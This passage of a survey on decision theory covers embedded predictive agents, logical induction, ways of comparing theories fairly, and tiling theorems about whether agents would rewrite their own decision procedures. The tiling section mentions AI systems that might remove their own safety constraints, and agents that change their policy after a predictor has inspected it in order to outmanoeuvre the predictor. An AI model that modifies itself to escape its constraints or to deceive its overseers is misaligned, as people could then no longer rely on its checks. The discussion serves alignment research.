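where h is everything that has happened so far, P(λ | h, a) is its probability that it lives in universe λ given h and a, and V(λ, h, a) is the reward it would collect in that universe.

Consider a single prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent gives probability w to universes where the other player runs the same program and so makes the same choice. In the remaining universes the two choices are independent. In both cases she initially thinks each player equally likely to cooperate or defect. Her options are then worth

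cooperating: 2 × (1 + w)/2 = 1 + w
defecting: 3 × (1 − w)/2 + 1 × (1 + w)/2 = 2 − w

and she cooperates if w is above one half. A CDT agent with the same beliefs would hold the other player's chance of cooperating at one half, value cooperation at 1 and defection at 2, and defect.

Meulemans and colleagues give a reason to expect w to be substantial. A universe that contains the same program twice has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, so a prior that favours simplicity also favours universes with similar agents. They prove that such priors always link an agent's policy to its environment to some degree, but they don't prove that the link is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

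Meulemans and colleagues classify the theory as evidential because the agent conditions on its acts. In their view, CDT's interventions make sense only for an agent outside the system it is modelling. Within a universe that includes the agent, a decision is one more event, and ignoring what it indicates about similar agents makes predictions worse. A causal decision theorist can reply that interventions separate what an act causes from what it merely indicates, and were never meant to describe where acts come from. That distinction still applies to an agent inside the world. Meulemans and colleagues also have a practical reason for conditioning on acts. Current AI models that predict sequences of text or events estimate conditional probabilities and are hard to use for representing interventions.

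This approach avoids the logical counterfactuals that FDT requires. The agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* doesn't know which program it is running, so when it considers cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which its program cooperates. As far as it knows, it may live in one of those universes, so it isn't supposing anything impossible.

Meulemans and colleagues claim only to capture "some of the core intuitions" of FDT, and that claim is about right. Their agent can cooperate with a copy of itself and take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem. But because it conditions on its observations as well as its acts, it should behave like other EDT agents, and not as FDT recommends, when the boxes are transparent, when Omega asks for money, and when the termite letter arrives.

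The theory also does not guarantee cooperation. If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, they converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best by its own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong about acts the agent never takes. For example, an agent might believe that departing from its usual policy would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. It would then never depart from the policy and never discover the mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy the agent's best response. To obtain the grain of truth, they again need a shared oracle that no computer can implement exactly.

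### Acts with probability zero

The self-predicting agent relies on being unsure what it will do, but it may lose this uncertainty as it learns about itself. Conditioning on an act requires dividing by its probability, which is impossible if that probability is zero. An EDT agent that is certain it will take both boxes therefore can't calculate the value of taking one. CDT agents and pragmatic planners can still evaluate an act they are certain not to take, because they don't divide by its probability.

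Huttegger uses continuity to define probabilities conditional on an act that has probability zero. If the agent is certain that she will take both boxes, her probabilities conditional on one-boxing are the limits they approach as her probability of one-boxing goes to zero. Meulemans and colleagues instead require a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent must give every finite sequence of acts and observations a positive probability. The agent can meet this requirement by giving some probability to a universe in which everything happens at random. In the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge, the agent follows a rule borrowed from proof-based agents and immediately takes any act to which it assigns probability zero, which gives it a reason never to assign that probability. An agent can also choose at random on rare occasions, so that every act has some chance of happening.

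All four remedies give the agent a number, but it may be the wrong one. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma above gives 99.9% to a universe in which she and her copy both defect, and 0.1% to one in which each chooses by a fair coin toss. If she cooperates, she must be in the random universe, where the other player cooperates only half the time. Her options are therefore worth

cooperating: ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1
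defecting: just over 1.0005

and she defects, although she and her copy would each get 2 if they both cooperated. Her calculation correctly describes what cooperation would indicate, given that in her model it happens only by accident. But she wanted to know what would happen if she cooperated for a good reason.

Acting at random has a similar defect when someone can predict the random choices. If Newcomb's predictor leaves the opaque box empty whenever it foresees a random choice, the agent will get nothing each time she randomly takes only that box. She will conclude that she should take both boxes, even if the predictor would have filled the opaque box for an agent who deliberately took it alone.

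### Probabilities for unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows mathematically from what it knows. If the agent knows its own source code, that includes its own choice. To be uncertain about its choice, it needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published a theory of such probabilities, called logical induction, in 2016.

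"Logical Induction" describes the agent's beliefs as prices in a market. A ticket for each mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the ticket's price on a given day is the agent's probability for the statement. A separate process proves more and more theorems over time. Traders are programs that read the prices and decide, reasonably quickly, what to buy and sell. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

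This condition implies that the price of every provable statement approaches $1 and the price of every refutable one approaches zero. It also implies that if some fast program can list a series of theorems, the logical inductor learns to give them high probabilities as they come up, even if their proofs are too long to find in time. If no fast program can find a pattern in the distant binary digits of π, the prices for those digits approach one half, the same probability that Omega's customers assign when Omega uses a digit instead of a coin.

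Garrabrant and his colleagues showed that prices with this property exist by giving an algorithm that computes them, though far too slowly for practical use. Each day, the algorithm searches for prices at which the traders' combined orders can't make a significant profit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the traders' orders change gradually as prices change.

Logical inductors handle self-reference much as reflective oracles do. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying it; if the price were clearly above, the statement would be false and they would profit by selling. Over a series of such statements, one for each day, the prices approach 50 cents. No trader can exploit these prices, because that would require reacting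 to arbitrarily small price differences.

An agent could use these prices to estimate what it will get from each act. It can then be uncertain about its own program without breaking any rule, but the prices don't settle what would happen if it acted differently. The price of "I get $10" given "I take the $10" is the price of a bet that is called off unless the agent takes the $10. If the agent always takes the $5, every such bet is called off. No trader can then make money by correcting the price, so the agent may go on believing that taking the $10 would get it nothing.

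## How can decision theories be compared fairly?

Each of these procedures has defenders who say that agents do better by following it than by following its rivals. Comparing the agents' winnings doesn't settle the dispute in Newcomb's problem, because everyone agrees on the amounts but people disagree about what they prove.

### The argument from winnings

One-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. In 2012 Arif Ahmed and Huw Price used this difference to argue against CDT. Everyone can see that one-boxing has the higher average return, they argued, so CDT agents choose an option that foreseeably does worse.

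Lewis had already given the two-boxers' reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), which is that they never had a choice about the million because it was not in the box when they chose. He agrees with Gibbard and Harper that if a good enough predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will end up richer.

Lewis didn't expect this to persuade a one-boxer. Suppose the predictor announces that it will now leave the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. EDT counts a choice as rational if the agent expects it to bring her a million, so the predictor would have to reward a choice that EDT counts as both rational and irrational, which is impossible. A CDT agent can know before she chooses that people who reason as she does leave poorer. An EDT agent who can't see into the box is never in that position, so she can consistently reject the two-boxers'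 reply. Lewis called the result a standoff, and Terry Horgan, who opposes CDT, called it a stalemate.

Two-boxers have since developed the point about what was available to each group. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He also devises a new problem in which he thinks an argument from winnings succeeds against EDT. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, stages a debate in which a two-boxer objects that the comparison is between people with different opportunities. The two-boxer ends up with a new causal theory that connects rationality with how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. A one-boxer can answer that the opportunities differ only because the predictor could tell how each group would choose.

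### What should the test vary?

The argument from winnings also supports EDT only weakly. When both boxes are transparent, EDT agents take both, and the second is usually empty, so they end up as poor as CDT agents. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, concludes that EDT's winnings in Newcomb's problem don't vindicate it, because its success doesn't generalise to other environments.

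Greene wants decision theorists to test theories as pharmacists test drugs, but with thought experiments instead of trials. The tester has to choose what to vary. If she varies the act and holds fixed everything it doesn't cause, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, whether or not the boxes are transparent. If she varies the agent's decision theory, the predictor responds to the change, and agents whose theory recommends one-boxing do better in both versions of the problem. Greene therefore thinks that people who reason causally can favour one-boxing. On his view, they disagree with two-boxers about what to vary, not about how to define expected utility.

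Greene sets three conditions on a proper test. The agent's beliefs must be accurate, she must have unlimited capacity to think, and her reward must not depend on her decision theory as such. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that doesn't count against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who took a flu drug wouldn't count against the drug. Newcomb's predictor meets the third condition because it rewards people for a predicted act, however they come to choose it. For the same reason, Greene denies that the predictor rewards people *for* being irrational. Lewis can accept this, since he claims only that the act it rewards is irrational.

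Greene's causal test excludes cases in which the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, because her decision theory can't have affected the forecast. Greene says that a test of such a case measures the success of whatever produced the agent, not of her own reasoning. Updateless theorists would not accept this limit. Greene finds a related problem in Meacham's proposal that agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do before they had any evidence. If such an agent reasons causally, she must first estimate, without any evidence about the date, how likely it is that the prediction still lies ahead. In the usual Newcomb problem, she takes both boxes if that probability is below about 0.1%. Greene doubts that anyone could say what the probability should be.

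Yudkowsky and Soares had made the bolder claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every "fair" problem, meaning one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does or would do. Schwarz objects that each side will interpret "depends" differently. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control.

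### Decision points, procedures and problems

Abram Demski offered definitions in 2026 that don't rely on anyone's reading of "depends":

- A decision point is a set of beliefs and values together with the available actions.
- A decision procedure is a function that takes a decision point and returns an action.
- A decision problem is a function, possibly a random one, that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, meaning a complete record of what happened.

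A decision problem works like a program that can run the agent's procedure any number of times. It can test what the procedure would do at several decision points, including some that never arise, but it can't read the procedure's source code. Every such problem is fair because two procedures that return the same action at every decision point get the same results, so CDT agents can't do worse because of their reasoning alone. The modal optimality theorem used a narrower condition, under which results could depend only on the action actually taken.

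Greene's requirement of accurate beliefs also needs a definition, because what is true in a problem may depend on which procedure faces it. Write δ for a procedure and P_δ for the probabilities of the various worlds when δ faces the problem. Each time the problem runs δ, it supplies an observation o and some beliefs. Demski calls the problem observation-calibrated for δ if those beliefs are equal to

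P_δ(· | o)

for every o that has some chance of occurring. The agent's estimates of utility must be accurate in the same way. If o never occurs, there are no true frequencies for her beliefs to match, and the condition doesn't apply.

### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion has the same structure as the kitten case and is the standard example against EDT. In it, a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also causes cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, and the agent would enjoy it whether or not she has the lesion. CDT agents smoke, while EDT agents supposedly abstain because smoking is evidence of the lesion.

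Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that the agent believes 50% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have it. These figures are consistent if one person in three smokes. Now suppose that everyone in the problem is a CDT agent. They all smoke, so 20% of smokers have the lesion, not 50%. The agent's beliefs are false of people who reason as she does. If she had true beliefs about people like herself, she would learn nothing about her genes from smoking. A CDT agent with true beliefs therefore can't face the smoking lesion problem as described.

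Any decision procedure can be put into the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, though it may seem to have the same defect because an agent who would take one box will hardly ever see an empty one. The predictor fills the box if it predicts that δ would take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty. A CDT agent would take both, so she nearly always finds it empty. When the predictor errs and she finds it full, her belief that it is full is true.

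Calibration makes an EDT agent certain what she will do, so she again needs a way to evaluate acts with probability zero. One of Demski's remedies is to let her act at random on rare occasions. In the smoking lesion, the standard example against EDT, these random acts would be independent of her genes. If her beliefs were accurate, she would find smokers and non-smokers equally likely to have the lesion. She would therefore smoke, and the case would no longer count against EDT.

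Greene reaches the same conclusion about smoking without asking whether the problem is possible. Neither an agent's choice nor its decision theory affects whether it has the lesion, so an agent who abstains gives up the pleasure of smoking for no benefit.

Lewis anticipated this kind of argument when he answered defences of EDT that, like Eells's, appeal to self-knowledge. He granted that no Newcomb problem can arise for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes knowing oneself. But he thought a decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, and nobody knows herself completely. He argues in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that anyone who is still deliberating must be unsure of her beliefs, her desires or the standards she will follow, which would mean that a theory requiring complete self-knowledge could not advise anyone.

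Demski replies that Lewis is thinking like an adviser. A designer doesn't build flaws into an agent on purpose, and shouldn't reject a procedure because it fails when someone gives it false beliefs. If an agent using a procedure could never encounter a certain problem, that usually counts in the procedure's favour. Demski admits that there are exceptions, and that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances. He would give up calibration only in exchange for some guarantee about what agents learn. This answers Lewis if the aim is to choose a design, but someone who suspects that she has the lesion and doesn't know why she wants a cigarette still has to decide whether to smoke.

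### Optimal on each problem, but not on all

A procedure affects the outcome of a decision problem only through what it would choose at the various decision points. Its policy is the complete list of these choices, so the policy determines how well the procedure does. If a UDT 1.1 agent's prior matches the probabilities in the problem, no procedure does better on average. In this sense UDT is optimal on every observation-calibrated problem, including counterfactual mugging and both versions of Newcomb's problem.

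But the problem doesn't supply the prior. It supplies only the beliefs the agent has after her observation, and those may be the same in two problems that call for different actions. Suppose Omega's coin lands heads, and Omega asks for $10 under the usual rules. If the coin was fair, a policy of paying was worth $45. If it had only a 1% chance of landing tails, paying was worth

0.99 × (−$10) + 0.01 × $100 = −$8.90

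and the best policy was to refuse. After seeing heads, the agent is certain of heads in both cases. If her beliefs cover only how the coin landed and what her payment will do now, and not how likely each result was beforehand, she faces the same decision point twice. A single procedure has to return the same action both times, so it can't be optimal in both problems.

Each calibrated problem therefore has an optimal version of UDT, but no version is optimal for all of them. The modal theorem had a similar gap, since modal UDT needed different true sentences for different problems. Greene also suspects that no decision theory is best in every proper test. UDT needs a prior that the decision point doesn't include, which Demski regards as a real drawback. An EDT agent needs only the decision point, and a CDT agent needs only the decision point and causal information. One could include the original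 prior in each decision point, and Demski thinks this might lead to a form of open-mindedness.

The definition of calibration isn't neutral either. When the predictor in the transparent problem asks what the agent would do on seeing a full box, she believes that the box is full, although there may be no money in it. Demski considers a stricter rule that forbids this by requiring her beliefs to be accurate across every occasion on which the problem runs her procedure, including those the predictor imagines. She would then know only that the box *seems* full and that she might be imaginary. An updateful agent with such beliefs can have good reason to take one box, as in Neal's argument about simulations. Demski prefers the looser rule because it covers more problems, but he can imagine concluding that the two are equally general. A defender of CDT could reasonably insist on the stricter rule.

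### Choosing a theory for a whole population

Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026) criticizes philosophers for calling one theory better than another without stating a measure of performance. The paper takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who can change how everyone makes decisions, perhaps through education. It treats the agent's decision theory as a variable, D, which the policy-maker can set to any theory d. It measures the performance of d by E(U(d)), the average utility people would get if everyone used d.

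Sjölander assumes that agents have correct models of whatever their theory tells them to maximise, and that their theory affects their utility only through the act it leads to. Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as EDT, and a third theory, personal decision theory, does at least as well as any other. Sjölander defines CDT as maximising the average result of an act across the population, whereas an agent who follows personal decision theory maximises what she herself would get. If smoking benefits 60% of people and harms the rest, every CDT agent smokes, while agents who follow personal decision theory smoke only if it benefits them. Sjölander suspects that some writers had personal decision theory in mind when they wrote about CDT.

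Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because the predictor may notice which theory people follow. With the usual sums, the average winnings under a theory d are

$1,000 × (chance of taking both boxes) + $1,000,000 × (1 − chance that the predictor expects this)

CDT agents take both boxes. EDT agents take one if, in the current population, the predictor expects two-boxing at least 0.1 percentage points more often from two-boxers than from one-boxers. Sjölander also assumes that the predictor treats two theories alike if they lead everyone to the same act. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor would be to expect two-boxing if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Switching everyone from EDT to CDT gains them $1,000 each and costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so EDT does better if Δ is above 0.1 percentage points and CDT does better if it is below.

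A predictor's accuracy alone doesn't make EDT the better theory. A predictor who relies on age, sex and education may be right about most people today, but those facts don't change when the policy-maker changes how people decide. Δ is then zero, and EDT agents give up $1,000 without gaining anything. If the predictor instead reads people's eye movements or brain activity, the predictions may change when people decide differently.

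Sjölander's "correct" models are not calibrated in Demski's sense. An EDT agent's model has to match the population before the policy-maker intervened, when some people presumably followed neither theory. In the smoking lesion, EDT agents abstain because smoking and cancer are correlated in that mixed population. Once everyone follows EDT, nobody smokes, and the old figures no longer describe the population. That CDT beats EDT in this case therefore depends on giving EDT agents beliefs that Demski would call false.

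A theory under which people choose at random can beat both. Let p be the probability of taking both boxes, and q(p) the probability that the predictor expects it. Average winnings are

$1,000 × p + $1,000,000 × (1 − q(p))

If raising p always raises q by less than a thousandth as much, p should be 1, as under CDT. If it always raises q by more than that, p should be 0, as under EDT. Otherwise, the best p can be where the slope of q is 1/1,000 and increasing. A simpler case is a predictor who always forecasts the likelier act. Someone who takes both boxes 49% of the time then always finds the million and averages $1,000,490. Nozick's stipulation about random choices rules this out.

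### An evolutionary contest

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) was an earlier attempt to settle the matter, using a computer simulation in which agents following different theories played games and reproduced according to their winnings. In each generation, 1% of the agents died and 1% were copies of existing agents, with the odds favouring high scorers. Another 0.1% switched to a random type.

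The first game was a prisoner's dilemma. Each player scored 7 points if both cooperated and 4 if both defected; if only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator 1. The 10,000 agents were divided equally between FDT agents, agents who always defected (standing in for CDT) and agents who always cooperated. Before each game, each player received a signal of the other's type that was 90% accurate. FDT agents cooperated only when the signal identified the other player as an FDT agent. In the first generation, their expected score was 6.8 points per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and over 750 generations they took over the population. When the signal's accuracy was 60% or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They needed an accuracy of about 65% to become dominant.

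The second game was the transparent Newcomb problem, with 3,000 agents, prizes of 1,000 and 10,000, and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. FDT agents soon took over, even when the starting population was all CDT agents. When Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly became dominant in three of six runs. In a third game, players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper concedes that the CDT agents reasoned rather shallowly, since they ignored one another when estimating the average.

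The prisoner's dilemma fails Greene's test of fairness. The signal showed a player's type, not what she would do, so opponents would have defected more often against an agent who behaved exactly like an FDT agent but carried another label. The Newcomb game is fair, but its result follows from simple arithmetic. With those prizes, one-boxers average 9,910 per round and two-boxers 1,100, so one-boxers will become the majority in any program that copies high scorers. Causal decision theorists never denied that one-boxers get richer. Topper also left out EDT agents, and CDT agents who care about others, which Schwarz thinks evolution could have produced instead.

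### Different questions, or rival answers?

Perhaps the theories don't conflict. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player also needs rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* similarly distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them. CDT and EDT are standards for acts. He reads most of the claims for FDT as claims about which procedure serves an agent best over her life, so he finds it odd to present the three as rivals. He adds that the best procedure depends on the world and on how much the agent can calculate. It will be a messy collection of shortcuts, he thinks, and won't resemble any of the three theories.

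Cole Wyeth's *what makes a theory of intelligence useful* separates three subjects. Action theory concerns the best action, policy theory the best policy when the environment may read it, and agent theory the best way to build a physical agent with limited computing power.

Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wanted selfish agents to prosper might be wise to build them to follow FDT. But he prefers to test a theory across many different situations, regardless of how the agent got into them. By that measure CDT agents generally do better, since someone who sees a full box gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. In Demski's terms, Schwarz scores each decision point separately, while Demski scores whole problems. Schwarz says he can't prove that his test is the right one.

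Demski has two arguments against treating the subjects as separate. The first is that decision points are too small a unit even for judging a single choice. The smoker's beliefs are coherent on their own, and we can't tell from them alone that no CDT agent could truly hold them. To find that out, we have to ask how a procedure could get into the situation, which involves a whole decision problem. The second is that if we then judge procedures by their average results on such problems, one-boxing is better in the transparent case. MacAskill can accept the first argument and reject the second, since checking that a situation is possible doesn't commit him to counting what happens in other situations.

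The second argument is that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, much as the parts of an animal all serve its way of life. Good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another, but a theory does this if it endorses a disposition to leave the $1,000 and then tells the agent to take it. The agent also has to either take the money or leave it. If policy theory has no advice for her when she sees the full box, it doesn't conflict with CDT, but it doesn't help her choose either. If it advises her to leave the $1,000, the two theories disagree about what she should do.

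Demski recognises that his principle against inner conflict doesn't establish UDT. Suppose an agent cares only about what happens in the real world, and treats her uncertainty about Omega's coin toss as part of her uncertainty about what she cares about. She can then refuse to pay, as she can when *Geometric UDT* treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses, without working against any purpose that all her decisions share. Demski says he hasn't worked out the details.

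## Would an agent keep its own decision theory?

Demski's principle against inner conflict suggests a way to test a theory without comparing winnings, which is to offer an agent a free chance to rewrite how it will make its later choices. If it accepts, its theory has recommended its own replacement. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time, as a tile repeats across a floor. Demski's project description, *Seeking Collaborators*, counts tiling as a severe requirement that most existing decision theories fail. He also thinks tiling matters in practice, because an AI system that would remove its own safety constraints is dangerous even if nobody plans to give it the chance.

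### What a CDT agent would turn into

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that a predictor will examine her on Tuesday and offer her Newcomb's two boxes on Wednesday. If she changes on Monday what she will choose on Wednesday, the change will help cause the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she would pay up to $979,000 to make herself take only one box.

She would not make herself always take one box, though. If the predictor had examined her on Sunday, nothing she did on Monday could affect the prediction, and making herself take one box would lose her $1,000. So she makes herself take one box if the predictor's information about her comes from after the change, and both boxes if it comes from before, even if the two predictors are equally accurate. For the same reason, she will cooperate with copies of herself made after Monday and defect against copies made earlier.

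*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* illustrates the consequences of this with a problem called Retro Blackmail. A blackmailer has the agent's original source code and makes demands only of agents it expects to pay. The agent can now rewrite itself to refuse all such demands. If the original program would make that change, the blackmailer will foresee it and leave the agent alone. But a CDT agent reasons that it can't affect the choice made by the instance the blackmailer is modelling, so it declines the change. It also declines to adopt any other theory that would have made the change. A designer therefore can't rely on a CDT agent to correct its own decision theory. Neal's argument may avoid this result, since an agent that thought it might be the modelled instance would have a causal reason to make the change.

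EDT agents also want to change their decision theory. An EDT agent who expected the XOR blackmailer's letter would rewrite herself to refuse to pay, since paying is the worse policy when judged before the letter arrives.

### Copies with unequal roles

FDT agents give the better response in all these cases without rewriting themselves. But a critic argued in 2025 that FDT, as first formulated, would replace itself in a slightly lopsided prisoner's dilemma. Someone copies an agent exactly, then picks one of the two at random to be the guard and makes the other the inmate. Each learns her own role before choosing, and the guard always gets one point more than an inmate would in her position. Adding that point to an ordinary dilemma gives, for example:

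| | Inmate cooperates | Inmate defects |
|---|---|---|
| Guard cooperates | Guard 3, inmate 2 | Guard 1, inmate 3 |
| Guard defects | Guard 4, inmate 0 | Guard 2, inmate 1 |

The players have different observations, so in FDT's formula their choices come from two different nodes, FDT(P, G, guard) and FDT(P, G, inmate). When the guard supposes that her node returns "cooperate", the inmate's node doesn't change, so defecting gets her one point more whatever the inmate does. The inmate reasons the same way, and both defect. Before the roles are assigned, mutual defection is worth an average of 1.5 points to each player, and mutual cooperation 2.5. An FDT agent who foresaw the game would therefore rewrite herself to cooperate in either role.

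Adding a node for the code the two players share, with arrows to both outputs, doesn't help, because supposing a value for the guard's node cuts the arrow into it. The agent has to intervene further upstream, on the whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares had mentioned in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that does this, and the critic agreed that it seems to escape the problem. Dai had made the same repair when he replaced UDT 1.0 with UDT 1.1.

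### A proof for whole policies

Earlier research on tiling studied agents that had to prove their later actions acceptable, and Löb's theorem obstructed those proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues build on his observation to give what they believe are the first published tiling theorems for UDT.

They mark some actions as self-modifying. Each of these forces certain entries in the agent's policy, and each has a harmless twin that looks the same from outside. A robot might rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron, for instance, or only pretend to. A policy π then has an effective policy, eff(π), which one finds like this:

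1. Replace a self-modifying action in π with its harmless twin.
2. Overwrite the entries that the action would have changed.
3. Repeat until no self-modifying actions are left.

An agent might have the policy "On Monday, rewrite my response to Omega so that I pay; on heads, refuse." The corresponding effective policy is "On Monday, pretend to rewrite my response; on heads, pay." Demski and colleagues assume that the procedure for finding the effective policy always ends in a single answer, which excludes endless loops and changes to past actions. They also assume that every modification works.

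Their main assumption, Policy Fairness, is that an agent's prospects depend only on its effective policy:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E_p[u | π* = π₁] = E_p[u | π* = π₂]

The theorem for UDT 1.1 follows quickly.

1. Let π be any policy that includes self-modification.
2. eff(π) includes none, so applying the procedure to it again changes nothing. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy.
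3. By Policy Fairness, they have the same expected utility.
4. Every self-modifying policy is thus matched by an equally good policy without self-modification, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

It may still be indifferent, and nothing in the theorem stops an indifferent agent from rewriting itself.

The stated purpose of Policy Fairness is to exclude worlds that punish agents for their hardware or programming language, but it also excludes predictors that an agent can outmanoeuvre. Suppose a perfect Newcomb predictor reads an agent's entry for the boxes on Tuesday and ignores the possibility that she will change it overnight. An agent whose entry is "one box", and who changes it to "both boxes" after the predictor has read it, gets $1,001,000. An agent who acts the same way but whose entry was "both boxes" all along gets $1,000. Even a UDT 1.1 agent would want to rewrite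 herself in this case.

Other models of self-modification make stronger assumptions. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), what the agent expects to observe depends on its other actions but not on its modifications. This rules out any predictor who reads the new policy and fills the boxes accordingly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) drops the requirement that the agent be perfectly rational but keeps this restriction.

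Demski and colleagues find their own theorem unsatisfying for a different reason. A UDT 1.1 agent settles everything in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later choice. They want results that respect the Vingean Principle, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 name for the idea that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. Demski points out in *Seeking Collaborators* that reflective oracles don't help, because an agent with such an oracle can foresee its successor's behaviour.

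### Trusting choices one can't foresee

UDT 1.0 is a better candidate for such trust, because it chooses one action at a time while uncertain about the rest of its policy, but it doesn't always deserve it. Suppose an agent facing the red and green buttons expects to press red in the second round. Pressing red now is worth $5 to her, and pressing green is worth nothing. Pressing green now and forcing herself to press green later would be worth $10, so she would modify herself if she could.

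The second theorem excludes this case by assuming Policy Coordination. This says that if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then each of that policy's actions, considered on its own, must also look at least as good as the action she takes. Suppose an agent using UDT 1.0 strictly preferred a self-modifying action at some observation. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of her policy is just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, that version's action at that observation must look at least as good as the self-modifying one. That action isn't self-modifying, so she can't have strictly preferred to modify herself.

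Demski and colleagues object that this agent trusts herself only because they have assumed that she considers her decisions good. Their third theorem keeps the conclusion but replaces both assumptions with five others:

- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying action changes one entry, for a different observation, and can't install a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as doing its harmless twin and already having the forced action in one's policy.
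- Faith in Joint Argmax: consider the best pair of actions for two observations. The agent expects at least as much from "the best pair's action, whatever it is" at the second observation as she would if she knew which action that was.
- Action Coordination: she is certain that the action UDT 1.0 finds best at the second observation is the one in the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: she is certain that she follows UDT 1.0, though she need not know what it will tell her to do.

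The proof compares a self-modifying action now with the ordinary actions available now:

value of the self-modifying action
= value of (its harmless twin now, the forced action later)
≤ value of (the best pair of actions)
≤ value of (the best ordinary action now, "whatever the best pair contains" later)
= value of (the best ordinary action now, "whatever UDT 1.0 picks" later)
= value of the best ordinary action now

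Fine-Grained Fairness gives the first equality, and Faith in Joint Argmax gives the second inequality. The last two lines use Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure. This agent trusts her later choice because she knows how she will make it, as the Vingean Principle requires.

The theorem still doesn't cover the agent who expects to press red, since the action UDT 1.0 finds best for her isn't in the best pair, but it does allow for an agent who expects to press green. An earlier version, which Demski and colleagues put in an appendix, excludes both. It assumes that learning one of an agent's actions would never change which action is best elsewhere, whereas in the button game the best response to each color is that same color.

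Demski and colleagues are most worried about Faith in Joint Argmax. It requires the agent to know how good her later choice will be, or to overestimate it, without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. The proof also requires her to have accurate expectations about her own expectations, and the known framework for such reasoning isn't computationally feasible. They think one could relax the limit on self-modification, but not remove it for agents that learn, because no agent can learn from experience whether a permanent change to herself was good.

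### Doing without omniscience

These difficulties arise because the theorems give the agent unlimited time to think. Sam Eisenstat had already obtained a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction, which think for a finite time. Such an agent comes to trust its own future actions over those of any fast program, but only for a fixed number of steps. The result also assumes that payoffs depend only on actions, which excludes predictors, and its agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

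Combining logical induction with UDT is harder because an updateless agent judges policies by its prior, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that helps. Their example is a counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega bases the $100 on what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which ones it saw.

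It isn't clear what would replace the tosses when an agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's complete list of probabilities as its observation. But a sentence stating that list is far longer than any sentence on it, so the agent has no probability for its own observation. Eisenstat has proposed a way to assign such probabilities that makes each day's change of mind an ordinary Bayesian update. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this method, with some further conditions, will lead to a tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one.

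*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, from 2026, starts from the third theorem and lets the agent's faith in its later choice be wrong by up to ε. The error carries through the proof without growing, so no self-modifying action can look better than the best ordinary one by more than ε. If the agent faces the same choices over and over and learns what they are worth, the average error tends to zero. This also requires one of three further conditions:

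- What the agent does at one observation is no evidence about what it does at the other, and one of its actions is best whatever it does there.
- The action it actually takes is best whatever it does at the other observation. The agent can check this for itself, but it may settle for a policy that isn't the best overall.
- It commits itself to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely.

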